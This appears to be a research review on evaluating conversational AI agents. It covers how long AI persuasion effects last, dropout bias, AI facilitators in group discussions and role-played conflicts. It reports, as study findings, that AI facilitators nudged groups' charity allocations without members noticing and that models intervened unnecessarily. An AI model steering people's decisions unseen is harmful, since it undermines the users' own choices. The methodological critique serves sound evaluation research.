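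Changes in political opinion seem to fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults talked with a model about a political issue for nine minutes on average. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their opinions remained.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,782 people again five to ten months after conversations about UK policy, which typically lasted about 14 minutes. Among these people, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. The AI's lead shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but it still had the larger effect.

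These results suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and then more slowly. If 40% of the effect carried over from each month to the next, about 0.01% would remain after ten months, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% remained. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and issues.

A short-lived effect can still matter. In another of Hackenburg's experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, but the charity had already received the money from the first one.

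People may follow an agent's advice without gaining a lasting benefit. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice, but the group's well-being was no better in the long run than that of people who had casual conversations with it.

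### When people drop out

Participants who remain at week four may differ from those who began. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports a trial with 285 participants, of whom 51 were missing at the one-month follow-up, more from the chatbot group than from the control group. Those who left had started with an average depression score of 9.57, compared with 7.03 for those who stayed. Removing them lowers the average starting score from about 7.5 to 7.0, so depression would appear to improve even if nobody felt better. Satisfaction scores can likewise rise because dissatisfied users have left.

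Researchers sometimes exclude people who don't use an agent for long enough. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems*, a review, describes a trial that excluded 236 of 427 chatbot users because they hadn't completed at least 15 days. Those who remained were probably the users who found the chatbot most useful.

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 39% of them. They excluded people who missed three days in a row, wrote too few messages or didn't keep to their assigned mode. Someone who found the voice irritating and switched to typing could therefore be excluded from the voice results. The nine groups ended with similar numbers of people, but different kinds of people may have left each one. In Kirk's trial, 91% of those who had at least one session reached the end, with no significant difference between the groups, so its averages are easier to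 trust. But both trials paid people to continue, so neither shows how many would have stopped using the agent in ordinary use.

The standard remedy is an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone in the group they were originally assigned to, whether or not they used the agent. It estimates the effect of offering people the agent, which is usually what an organisation deciding whether to deploy it needs to know. Researchers should keep surveying people who stop using the agent, because those people may still be willing to answer questions.

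Some people will still not answer the follow-up survey. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to an agent and 100 to the usual service. After a month, 60 people in the agent group answer, and 45 of them say their problem is solved. In the other group, 90 answer and 60 say so. Which group did better depends on how many of the people who didn't answer had their problems solved.

| Assumption about missing people (invented data) | Agent | Usual service | Difference |
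|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 75% | 67% | +8 points |
| None solved their problem | 45% | 60% | −15 points |
| Only those in the usual-service group did | 45% | 70% | −25 points |
| Only those in the agent group did | 85% | 60% | +25 points |

The last two rows give the widest possible bounds, which are too wide to show whether the agent helps. Researchers can narrow the estimate by giving more weight to respondents who resemble the missing people. This works only if the recorded characteristics, such as age or initial loneliness, account for the relevant differences between those who stayed and those who left. Hackenburg and colleagues tried both reweighting and bounds, and the AI's lead in changing opinions remained.

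Researchers sometimes know the outcome for people who quit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so the researchers recorded their use as zero. For the 743 people who didn't reply, whose use was unknown, they applied a statistical correction based on who was likely to return. Like reweighting, this correction depends on assumptions that researchers can't fully check against the data.

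### When a short session is enough

Some agents are used as briefly in real life as in the test. A caller who wants tonight's bus time may never use the agent again, so the first session is the one that matters. A month of daily practice would make a test of such an agent less realistic, because participants would learn habits that a first-time caller doesn't have.

Short sessions can also predict results in daily use if the outcome is stable over time. In Kirk's trial, people found the friendly and formal versions about equally helpful, and this changed little over the month, even though the friendly versions lost most of their lead in engagingness. But helpfulness isn't always stable, because its ratings for personal conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to those for political ones, a faster relative decline than in engagingness.

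Even when a single session is realistic, researchers may need to measure the outcome later. A customer finds out days after the chat whether a refund has arrived, so a test that ends with the chat can't measure that outcome.

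## Ratings and results in short group discussions with an AI facilitator

Choosing what to measure is harder when an agent talks with several people at once. A group can agree without hearing from its quietest member, or enjoy a discussion that changes nobody's mind. Experiments with AI facilitators have recorded both what groups do and what members think of the discussion, and the two kinds of measure often give different results.

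### How an AI facilitator takes part

An AI facilitator is usually a language model connected to a group chat. As people post, software sends the model the conversation so far, and the model decides whether to step in. If it does, it might summarise the positions, invite a silent member to speak or raise an argument that nobody has mentioned.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tested two sets of instructions. The first told the model to summarise views and point out common ground without proposing numbers of its own. The second listed six problems, such as one person dominating or a group agreeing without giving reasons, and a remedy for each. Before sending any message, the model had to fill in a form with its reasoning, a yes or no on whether to speak, and the message itself. Both sets told it to stay silent if unsure. With the second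 set, the model reported a problem 1,682 times but sent only about 880 messages, so it must have sent no message about many of them.

Good timing is hard to put into instructions. In *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its own rules from facilitated conversations and participants' comments on them. Many of the 53 rules call for restraint, such as staying silent during a rapid exchange or just after one member has asked another a question.

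### Dividing money among charities

In November 2025, Parisi and colleagues recruited 879 participants through Prolific, counting a few people who took part twice, and put them in groups of three. In each round, members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and privately divided it again. Each group did three rounds, with new charities and a different facilitator condition each time. The researchers donated $7,200 and gave more weight to groups whose members agreed.

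The first study, with 204 participants, compared three language models using a one-sentence instruction. The second, with 675, compared the summarising and problem-spotting facilitators with no facilitator.

Participants weren't acting, since they gave their own opinions about real donations. The experiment's limits are that the discussions were short and lacked conflict. The researchers had also given participants a reason to agree.

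The consensus score is based on Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{all}}}, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{300\alpha+100}{4}$$

$D_{\text{same}}$ is the average squared difference between two members' shares for the same charity. $D_{\text{all}}$ is the average squared difference between any two of the group's nine shares. Perfect agreement scores 100, agreement no better than chance scores 25, and the researchers set negative scores to 0.

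In one group, members first proposed splits of 60/20/20, 45/30/25 and 40/30/30. For these splits, $D_{\text{same}}$ is about 111 and $D_{\text{all}}$ is 337.5, so alpha is 0.67 and the score is 75.

The score can be misleadingly low when everyone wants a nearly equal split. Three members who choose 34/33/33, 33/34/33 and 33/33/34 effectively agree, but they score 0. Parisi and colleagues also tried simpler distance measures, which showed no clear benefit from facilitation either.

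| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Problem-spotting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean consensus before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Mean consensus after | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Gain | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Median consensus after | 100 | 100 | 96.6 |
| Participants' messages per discussion | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Variance in messages per member | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "Felt heard" (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
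| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Neither facilitator significantly improved consensus. At least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement, which left little to improve. All the group members had read the same information, and none stood to lose anything.

The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. The gain was 2.9 points larger with the summarising facilitator than without a facilitator, and the standard error of this difference is roughly 3 if one treats the conditions as independent. A true benefit of eight points would be compatible with the data.

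Facilitation can help when groups have more room to improve. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups had to choose the one correct candidate. Groups deciding on their own did so 32.6% of the time, compared with 56.5% for groups with an AI facilitator. The charity experiment is therefore weak evidence about facilitators in general, and mostly shows that facilitation adds little when a group already agrees.

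### The money moved anyway

The facilitators affected how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the problem-spotting facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. Three charities shared each budget, so the average share was a third, and 5.5 points is about a sixth of that. The consensus score can't detect such a shift because it measures only how close members are to each other.

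Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators steered groups by repeating members' suggestions, which made unusual ones more prominent. In one discussion from the first study, one member gave two animal charities 50% each and an orphans' charity nothing, while another chose 40/40/20. The facilitator restated both splits. Nine seconds later, the member who had chosen 40/40/20 offered to drop the orphans' charity. The facilitator then proposed 50/50/0, and everyone accepted. All three members preferred animals, so they might have agreed on this split without the facilitator.

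The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory. With nine charities and two facilitators, there were 18 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The results for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, low enough to stay significant after correcting for 18 comparisons. But members of a group influence one another, so a test that treated their allocations as independent would overstate the certainty of the results.

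### What participants preferred

At the end of the second study, participants significantly preferred facilitated discussion. Those who liked the summarising facilitator mostly mentioned its recaps, and those who liked the problem-spotting one mentioned its questions. The researchers counted 196 comments about inclusivity across the two facilitators.

The transcripts don't show that facilitation made participation more equal. Members sent about five messages each, with a typical spread of 1.5, and facilitation hardly changed either figure. As with consensus, there was little room for improvement.

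Parisi and colleagues call the mismatch an "illusion of inclusion", but the evidence for it is mixed. Ratings of feeling heard, taken straight after each round, were no higher with a facilitator. The evidence that people felt more included comes from the reasons they gave for a preference they had just stated. People can also be better included without typing more, for example if a recap leads others to take up their idea, and a message count would not show this.

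In the first study, participants preferred the more talkative models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini each wrote more than 530 words per discussion, about five times as much as the three members combined. Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote 226 words, and participants liked it least. Yet consensus rose by 27.9 points in its groups, compared with 26.2 for Gemini and 17.3 for GPT-5 mini. A developer who chose by preference alone would have rejected the model with the largest gain, although the differences in gain weren't significant.

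People who said the outcome mattered to them were less likely to prefer having no facilitator (correlation of −0.32). Testing with paid strangers may therefore underestimate how much people with a real stake would want a facilitator.

### More arguments, lower ratings

Ratings can also be worse than results. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, on a program called ArgumentBot. Groups of four or five spent ten minutes discussing whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers had compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. After two, five and eight minutes, a language model compared the chat with the list, picked a missing argument at random and asked whether the group had considered it.

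The bot appeared as "Alex", with or without a label. The table gives the average number of distinct arguments that each group's human members mentioned.

| Name shown to the group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | 14.7 | 15.4 |
| Alex | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Alex (Moderator) | 16.2 | 17.4 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | not tested | 16.4 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | not tested | 16.6 |

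The bot introduced three arguments per discussion, and groups mentioned between 0.8 and 2.0 more arguments than they did without it. Members may have just been replying to the bot's arguments. That would be enough if the aim is to get more arguments considered, but it wouldn't show that the bot prompted new ideas. GPT-4o counted the arguments, and two of the researchers agreed with it on 80% of a sample of 100 comments.

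Disclosing that Alex was an AI made no significant difference. The estimated gain in arguments per person did fall from 0.23 to 0.15 standard deviations when the moderator had an AI label, so a small penalty is possible. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from one another.)

In the second experiment, people in all four bot conditions gave lower ratings for equal opportunity to contribute. In three of the four, they also found the discussion less representative. These effects were between 0.12 and 0.20 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the ratings of opportunity didn't fall. Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot seemed intrusive because its arguments often had little to do with the discussion, and ten minutes left little time for both the bot's arguments and the participants' own.

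They also report that the bot didn't change how evenly people participated, but their measure could hardly have detected a change. They divided each person's number of comments by the group's average and compared these ratios between conditions. Within a group, the ratios always average 1. If five people post four comments each, every ratio is 1. If one person posts 16 and the others post one each, the ratios are 4 for that person and 0.25 for each of the others, which also average 1. Comparing the spread of the ratios would have measured how evenly people participated.

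### Longer discussions

A facilitator's faults may be easier to notice in an hour-long session than in a five-minute one. *Focus Agent* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a spoken moderator with 23 people in five groups, who talked about screen time and wellbeing for 51 minutes on average. The agent had worked well with simulated participants, who always had something new to say. Real people spoke in unfinished sentences, and the agent often failed to detect that they had answered, so it repeated its questions. It was supposed to wait for five seconds of silence, but some people said it cut them off as they began to reply.

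Zhang and colleagues advise against using the agent as the only moderator. Their study had no comparison group, and a current model would probably understand people better than the version of ChatGPT they used. Still, a test with only simulated participants would have missed the problems they found.

A simpler tool may also work as well as an AI facilitator. In *Facilitating Automated Online Consensus Building through Parallel Thinking*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) had 16 three-person groups hold two 20-minute discussions each, one with an AI facilitator and one with three scripted messages. The AI facilitator got more mixed ratings for helping the group agree, probably because it often spoke at the wrong moment. The study could have missed this difference if it had compared the AI facilitator only with having no facilitator.

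In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) studied AI agents that joined discussions as ordinary participants instead of facilitators. In November 2026, they had 221 American students write about Thanksgiving in nine online threads, in visits of at least six minutes over four days. Some threads had no AI, some had generic agents, and some had agents with personas.

| | No AI | Generic AI | Persona AI |
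|---|---|---|---|
| Posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per person | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| "Felt heard" (1–7) | 4.5 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Thought someone was an AI | 61% | 66% | 64% |

Much of the fall in unanswered posts came from adding agents whose job was to reply. Surprisingly, students felt most heard in the generic AI threads, where people replied to each other least. Threads with persona agents had the fewest students without a reply, but students in those threads felt no more heard than students in threads without AI. Each condition had only three threads, so one unusually lively thread could account for much of the difference between conditions.

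### Why ratings and results separate

One possible reason is that participants are too polite to criticise something the researcher has built, especially if the researcher is paying them. They may also guess the hypothesis and try to confirm it. Psychologists call the cues that reveal what a study is about *demand characteristics*, a term that *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) traces to Orne in 1962.

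Neither explanation fits these experiments especially well. Parisi's participants tried discussions with and without a facilitator, so they could easily guess what interested the researchers, yet they were equally satisfied with both. Vuk's participants rated the discussion lower when the bot took part. The Focus Agent groups complained about the moderator in a session led by one of its developers.

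People probably judge a facilitator by its manner, such as whether it gives a clear recap or asks a good question. They can't see how much their group would have agreed without it, or that groups like theirs gave less to one charity. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), participants rated AI facilitators above human ones by 0.41 points for drawing out information and 0.59 for summarising, on a five-point scale. Their ratings of the task and the group were similar whichever facilitator they had. People may still have been right to like the recaps, since a recap can make a discussion easier to follow without changing the decision.

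Participants' expectations also matter. Liu and colleagues tried their self-written rules in 462 live conversations and compared them with 432 earlier ones that used researcher-written instructions. Reported friction fell from 1.60 to 1.42 on a five-point scale, while agreement rates were slightly, but not significantly, lower. The later participants had started out less favourable to AI facilitators, so the researchers subtracted each person's expectation from their later rating of the facilitator. This helps account for differences in attitude, but it doesn't make up for the lack of random assignment to the two sets of conversations.

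### How large demand effects are

Several large studies suggest that demand effects are usually small. Mummolo and Peterson (2019) ran survey experiments with more than 12,000 people and varied how much they told participants about the research aims. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that this information did little to change the measured effects.

In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (2018), De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth deliberately signalled to some participants that the researchers wanted a higher response, and to others that they wanted a lower one. The response people would give without any pressure to please the researchers should lie between the two results. Across 11 standard tasks and around 19,000 participants, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which the researchers consider modest.

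People can be more compliant when the signal is clear and they make the same choice twice. The online appendix by de Quidt and colleagues reports a version of the dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to share with another. The same people gave 0.51 standard deviations more with a signal in favour of giving than without it. Of 266 people, 180 changed their choice in the requested direction and seven changed it in the opposite direction.

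A demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations would be too small to create a large difference in ratings, but it could create or hide one the size of ArgumentBot's. Demand effects bias a comparison only if the conditions give participants different impressions of what the researcher wants. Chakraborty and colleagues reduced this risk by telling all participants that AI agents might take part, which may be why suspicion was about as common in threads without agents as in threads with them.

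The evidence on demand effects comes from surveys and economic games, so it may not apply to people rating an AI facilitator in a live group. Researchers could use the method of de Quidt and colleagues to check. They would tell some groups that they expect the facilitator to help and others that they expect it to hinder, then compare how the two sets of groups rate it.

### What a short session should record

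Researchers should record each member's choice privately before and after the discussion, and report which options gained or lost support as well as whether the group agreed. If the task has a correct answer, they should record whether the group found it. They should also choose a task that unaided groups often find difficult, because a facilitator can't improve a perfect score. They should test heated disputes separately.

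The transcript can show who spoke, who replied to whom, and whether anyone took up a quiet member's suggestion. When counting arguments, researchers should separate those the agent introduced from those the members came up with on their own.

Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may stop using a facilitator they dislike, however good its results. Members should answer the same questions after discussions with and without the agent, ideally before a researcher speaks to them. Asking about their attitude to AI beforehand helps researchers interpret the answers.

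Researchers can ask members privately, a week or more later, whether they still support the decision and have acted on it. In the charity experiment, the researchers made the donations themselves, but a workplace team has to carry out its own plan. Someone who agreed only because the five minutes were nearly up may not do their share.

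## Calm laboratory groups and high-conflict discussions

Most groups in tests of AI facilitators got on well. In the charity experiment, at least half of the discussions without a facilitator ended in perfect agreement. An organisation is more likely to want help with a group that argues, such as a housing co-operative where one member has reported another to the council. An agent that does no harm among friendly strangers may still make a conflict like that worse.

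### What makes a discussion high-conflict

*KODIS* (Hale, Rakshit and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes disputes from deal-making. People making a deal are thinking about what they might gain and can go elsewhere if the talks fail, whereas people in a dispute are thinking about something that has already gone wrong, usually with someone they can't easily replace. Anger in a deal often signals that someone has reached their limit, so the other side gives way, but in a dispute it tends to provoke more anger.

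Members of the co-operative have a shared history, so one may take a remark about the bins as a dig about last year's complaint. An agent that reads only today's messages would miss this. Laboratory groups usually consist of strangers, who have no such history.

The argument may also threaten someone's identity, as when a person is accused of being a bad neighbour or when their religion or nationality is the topic. Researchers often avoid this by assigning views or choosing a topic that few people feel strongly about. Donkers and Ziegler (2025), in *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, had 122 people spend ten minutes on an imitation social network where the debate was about universal basic income. They chose the topic partly because opinions on it are still easy to change. Participants found the polarised version of the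 debate more emotional than the moderate one, but each was alone with 30 artificial users who posted nothing new during the session, so nobody could reply to them.

In the co-operative, other members are watching, and it is embarrassing to back down in front of them. The loser can also retaliate next month. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues appeared under animal names and had no reason to expect to meet again. (Anonymity can also make people ruder, so pseudonyms don't reduce every kind of conflict.)

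Finally, some members may want to win, punish someone, or delay a decision until the others give up, rather than reach an agreement. Such people are less likely to volunteer for a discussion study, and those who do can leave whenever they like. Researchers also often pay groups for agreeing, which gives even a stubborn participant a reason to compromise.

Ethical rules prevent researchers from simply recreating all these conditions in the laboratory. For example, a researcher can't tell one participant that another has reported them to the council and then observe what happens.

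### Restricted range

Friction in Liu's groups averaged only 1.42 out of 5 with the self-written rules, even though one of their three tasks was to divide real money, with unequal bargaining power among members and no option to split it evenly.

An average of 1.42 leaves little room for serious quarrels. Let $p$ be the share of ratings that were 4 or 5. Even if every other rating was a 1, the average would be at least $1 + 3p$, so:

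$$1 + 3p \le 1.42, \qquad p \le 0.14$$

At most 14% of the ratings could have indicated strong friction, and the true share was probably much lower because some people will have chosen 2 or 3.

A study can't show how an agent's effect changes with the level of conflict if that level hardly varies, a problem statisticians call *restricted range*. The table gives invented effects for two agents, measured as the change in the percentage of members willing to meet again.

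| Friction in the group (invented data) | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | +5 |
| 2 | +4 | +3 |
| 4 | +4 | −1 |
| 5 | +4 | −3 |

A study with equal numbers of groups at levels 1 and 2 would find an average benefit of four points for each agent, but in a bitter dispute A would still help and B would do harm.

In principle, the researchers could notice that B's benefit is already falling between levels 1 and 2. But they would need a very large study. The standard error of the slope is roughly:

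$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the random variation in the outcome, $s$ is the standard deviation of friction across groups, and $n$ is the number of groups. If friction varies a quarter as much in the laboratory as in the field, the laboratory study needs 16 times as many groups to estimate the slope equally well. The researchers would also have to assume that the trend continues beyond level 2. It may not, since a reminder to be polite could calm an irritated group and enrage a furious one. Giving extra weight to very heated groups helps only if the study includes such groups.

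Friction ratings collected after a discussion are also ambiguous. Every group in Liu's study had a facilitator, so the facilitator may have caused some of the calm. Researchers can reduce this ambiguity by measuring hostility among members before the agent says anything.

### Role-played arguments

Researchers can get more conflict by starting the role-play from a real argument. Cho, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Model Moderators Improve the Health of Online Discourse?*, took 20 threads from Reddit forums on news, technology and science, each with a comment that Reddit had marked as controversial. They had 28 crowd workers continue the threads as the person who had written that comment. A moderator bot replied to the comment, the worker answered in character, and they took turns until each had written three messages.

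The workers then rated the bot from 0 to 4 on four questions: whether its feedback was specific, whether it was fair, and whether the bot had made them more cooperative and more respectful. Cho and colleagues compared five bots. Two used dialogue models trained to encourage considerate behaviour, and three used GPT-4 with different instructions. The bot that scored highest on all four questions acknowledged people's frustration, raised counterarguments and suggested better ways to make their point. However, its lead over every other bot was significant only for specificity and fairness. Cho and colleagues concluded that well-instructed models can give specific, fair feedback but struggle to make people more respectful or cooperative. The sample was small, averaging 36 rated conversations per bot.

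Other workers then read the finished conversations. They gave the GPT-4 bots similar ratings for specificity and fairness, but significantly lower ones for making the user cooperative and respectful. Cho and colleagues think observers can't see all the influence a user feels. The players may instead have found it easy to report a change in attitude because they had never been angry. The ratings are consistent with both explanations.

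The players also reported more change when they liked the character they were playing, with a correlation of 0.37 for both cooperation and respect. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people who sympathise with a character might defend it more stubbornly. If the pattern extended to real users, those who believe what they wrote might be easier to influence than the players were, but it may not extend, because liking a character is different from having one's own views attacked.

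The people who had written the comments, their opponents and the other readers were all absent. The bots also lacked a real moderator's powers. *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era* (Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues, 2025) describes an informal "escalation ladder" in which human moderators start with mild steps, then make threats, then take disciplinary action. A user may respond differently to a polite suggestion when it comes from someone who can ban them.

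KODIS, Hale and colleagues' collection of disputes, does include an opponent. It has 4,061 participants from more than 75 countries, most of them paired with another person and the rest with GPT-4. In each dispute, one side plays a buyer who ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and says the wrong one arrived. The other plays the seller, who says the listing was accurate and all sales were final. The researchers gave the two sides different versions of events and told each that the other had posted damaging reviews.

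Participants divided 100 points among the things they might want, such as a refund or an apology. They earned $3.50 plus a bonus of up to $3, depending on how many of their points they secured. About 18% of the disputes between people ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% of negotiations in an earlier deal-making dataset. In the disputes that failed, sellers tended to answer the buyer's anger with anger, and the buyer then became angrier. In one conversation, the seller called the buyer a liar and a thief.

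Hale and colleagues find the 18% remarkable because participants gave up money by walking away. But a participant who walked away still got a bonus of $0.70, 23% of the maximum. Anyone whose best available deal was worth less than 23 of their 100 points would earn more by leaving, so some participants may have walked away for the money rather than out of anger.

Hale and colleagues also point out that their participants were anonymous, had no existing relationship and faced no real consequences. The customers hadn't actually lost money, and the sellers had no reputation to protect. KODIS shows that role play can produce a quarrel, but there was no mediator, so it doesn't test whether an agent can settle one.

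### Real opinions without a direct argument

Other researchers have used people's own opinions but kept participants from arguing with each other directly. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator they called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 adults in the UK.

A group of about five people privately write short opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the leading statements. Members rank these themselves and privately criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write new versions, which the group also ranks. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

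In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as its human mediator. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators were fellow participants with some training and a financial incentive, not professionals. The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105 for the humans', although members still agreed with the machine's statements more after the researchers adjusted for length.

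Group members' views moved closer together after they used the AI mediator, but not when people exchanged opinions without one. This result is better evidence about disagreement than one from a group that agreed from the start. However, the researchers had screened the questions to reduce the risk of offensive comments, and they say such a system needs users who are prepared to contribute in good faith.

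Opponents could not answer each other directly, and the final statement committed nobody to anything. The lack of direct contact isn't necessarily a weakness of the experiment, because human mediators also sometimes meet each side separately, in what is called *caucus mediation*. If an organisation plans to use the machine with the sides kept apart, the experiment resembles the intended use in this respect, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that joins a live argument. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, which analyses the Habermas Machine, treats managing a live conversation as a separate task.

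A project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders came much closer to a real conflict. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, worked with more than 100 people between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. The group included both Jewish and Palestinian citizens of Israel, as well as Palestinians from Gaza and the West Bank. Over several rounds, the researchers combined language models with a ranking method that favours statements supported by both sides. This produced a set of joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and at least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with each statement.

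These participants weren't playing a role, and the history between their communities was real, but they already worked for peace. Israelis and Palestinians who reject peacebuilding, and would be most likely to resist a joint statement, were absent. The method also searches for statements that both sides like, so the 84% applies to the statements it found and not to how much the two sides agreed overall. Without a comparison group, the project can't show how much the AI contributed. It does show that willing people on opposite sides of a war can use such a process to produce something they both support.

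### Simulated quarrels

Simulated users have no feelings to hurt, so researchers can make them as hostile as they like. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems*, Tsirmpas, Androutsopoulos and Pavlopoulos (2026) had language models play ordinary users and trolls in group discussions with an AI facilitator. With careful instructions, the models stayed abusive throughout a discussion despite their safety training. They estimate that the same kind of experiment with people would cost 1,600 times as much.

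However, the simulated participants rarely stayed silent. In a real quarrel, someone may stop replying, leave, or complain privately to a friend. Part of a facilitator's job is to notice when someone has withdrawn, and a facilitator would get little practice at this in these simulations.

The AI facilitators also kept stepping in when it wasn't necessary, and the discussions deteriorated. By contrast, one of the facilitators in the charity experiment often reported a problem without sending a message. Tsirmpas and colleagues don't claim that their results would hold with people. They recommend simulation as a cheap way to find faults before recruiting human participants, which seems reasonable, because a facilitator that intervenes too often is likely to annoy real people as well.

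*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 disputes between people from KODIS with disputes simulated by four language models. Each model acted out the same scenario 250 times, playing both buyer and seller, with personality profiles that matched the spread of personalities among the human participants.

The anger score in the table combines the strength and duration of anger, as measured by an automatic classifier. The tactics gap compares the use of threats, appeals to rules, proposals and similar moves in the model's disputes and in human ones. A gap of zero would mean the model's disputes differed from human disputes no more than human disputes differed from each other.

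| Who played both sides | Anger score | Tactics gap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.286 | |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.469 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.472 | 0.125 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.498 | 0.102 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.653 | 0.018 |

All four models expressed more anger than people did, but their anger varied less from one dispute to another. Claude's tactics were the most similar to people's, although its anger differed from theirs the most. Claude almost never walked away, while Gemini walked away in 53% of its disputes. A facilitator tested on Claude's disputes would therefore encounter plenty of angry language but hardly anyone leaving.

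In *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) looked at how each side responded to the other. GPT-4o mini readily turned a calm exchange into a hostile one, while Claude nearly always answered hostility with something milder. People did both, depending on the conversation. People also tended to argue about the facts first and make proposals and concessions later, whereas the models mostly opened with proposals and made concessions sooner. An agent that helps people establish what happened would therefore have little to do in these simulations.

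In the later study, all three models got worse deals when they were assigned more agreeable personalities. Among people, none of the five personality traits significantly predicted how good a deal they got, though with only 248 disputes, the researchers could have missed a small effect. A tester who makes a simulated user less agreeable therefore can't assume that it will behave like a disagreeable person.

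These models are now old, and newer ones may imitate quarrels better. But Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the human disputes were also role-played. The participants were strangers arguing over a jersey that neither had bought or sold, so even a model that matched them perfectly might not behave like people in a real dispute.

### Deciding when to step in

Timing matters more when people are angry. Korre and colleagues warn that a facilitator may let an argument escalate by waiting too long, or make people more hostile by stepping in unnecessarily. Even experienced moderators aren't confident they can recognise the early signs of escalation.

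In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave ten specialists in computational social science and six openly available language models six-comment excerpts from online and spoken discussions. The specialists and models judged whether a facilitator should encourage good behaviour, discourage bad behaviour or do nothing. The study compared their judgements on the 721 excerpts that remained after the specialists rejected others as malformed.

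Most of the specialists usually chose to do nothing. The models chose to intervene much more often, especially to offer encouragement. In 36 excerpts, no specialist agreed with the choice that most models made. The researchers examined five of these where the models agreed with one another most strongly, and found people telling stories or exchanging experiences. The models apparently chose to praise conversations that were already going well without intervention.

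The researchers also tested whether models could predict when the original facilitator had spoken. Most models predicted too few interventions in debates, radio programmes and similar discussions, and too many in disputes between Wikipedia editors, although the human facilitators didn't step in noticeably more often there. Tsirmpas and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the models overreact to hostile language. An agent with this fault could seem suitably restrained in a calm laboratory group but become intrusive once people start arguing.

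A smaller model trained for the task was more reliable, but still not very accurate. In the Wikipedia disputes, it found 72% of the points where a facilitator had stepped in, but 59% of the points it flagged were false alarms.

These findings don't show that the specialists were right to hold back, because nobody observed what would have happened if they had chosen differently. The readers didn't know the participants' history or the community's rules, and most of the discussions were in English. The excerpts also included comments by the original facilitators, which may have made further help seem unnecessary. The language models were compressed versions of fairly old systems, so current agents may judge timing better. Liu's facilitator, for example, worked from written rules about when to stay silent and took 25% fewer turns than the version with researcher-written instructions.

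### Practising a skill and estimating an effect

Defenders of role play can point out that human mediators train with role-played disputes, and that invented disputes can stir real emotions. KODIS supports the second point, and some of Cho's participants said acting as someone else was emotionally taxing.

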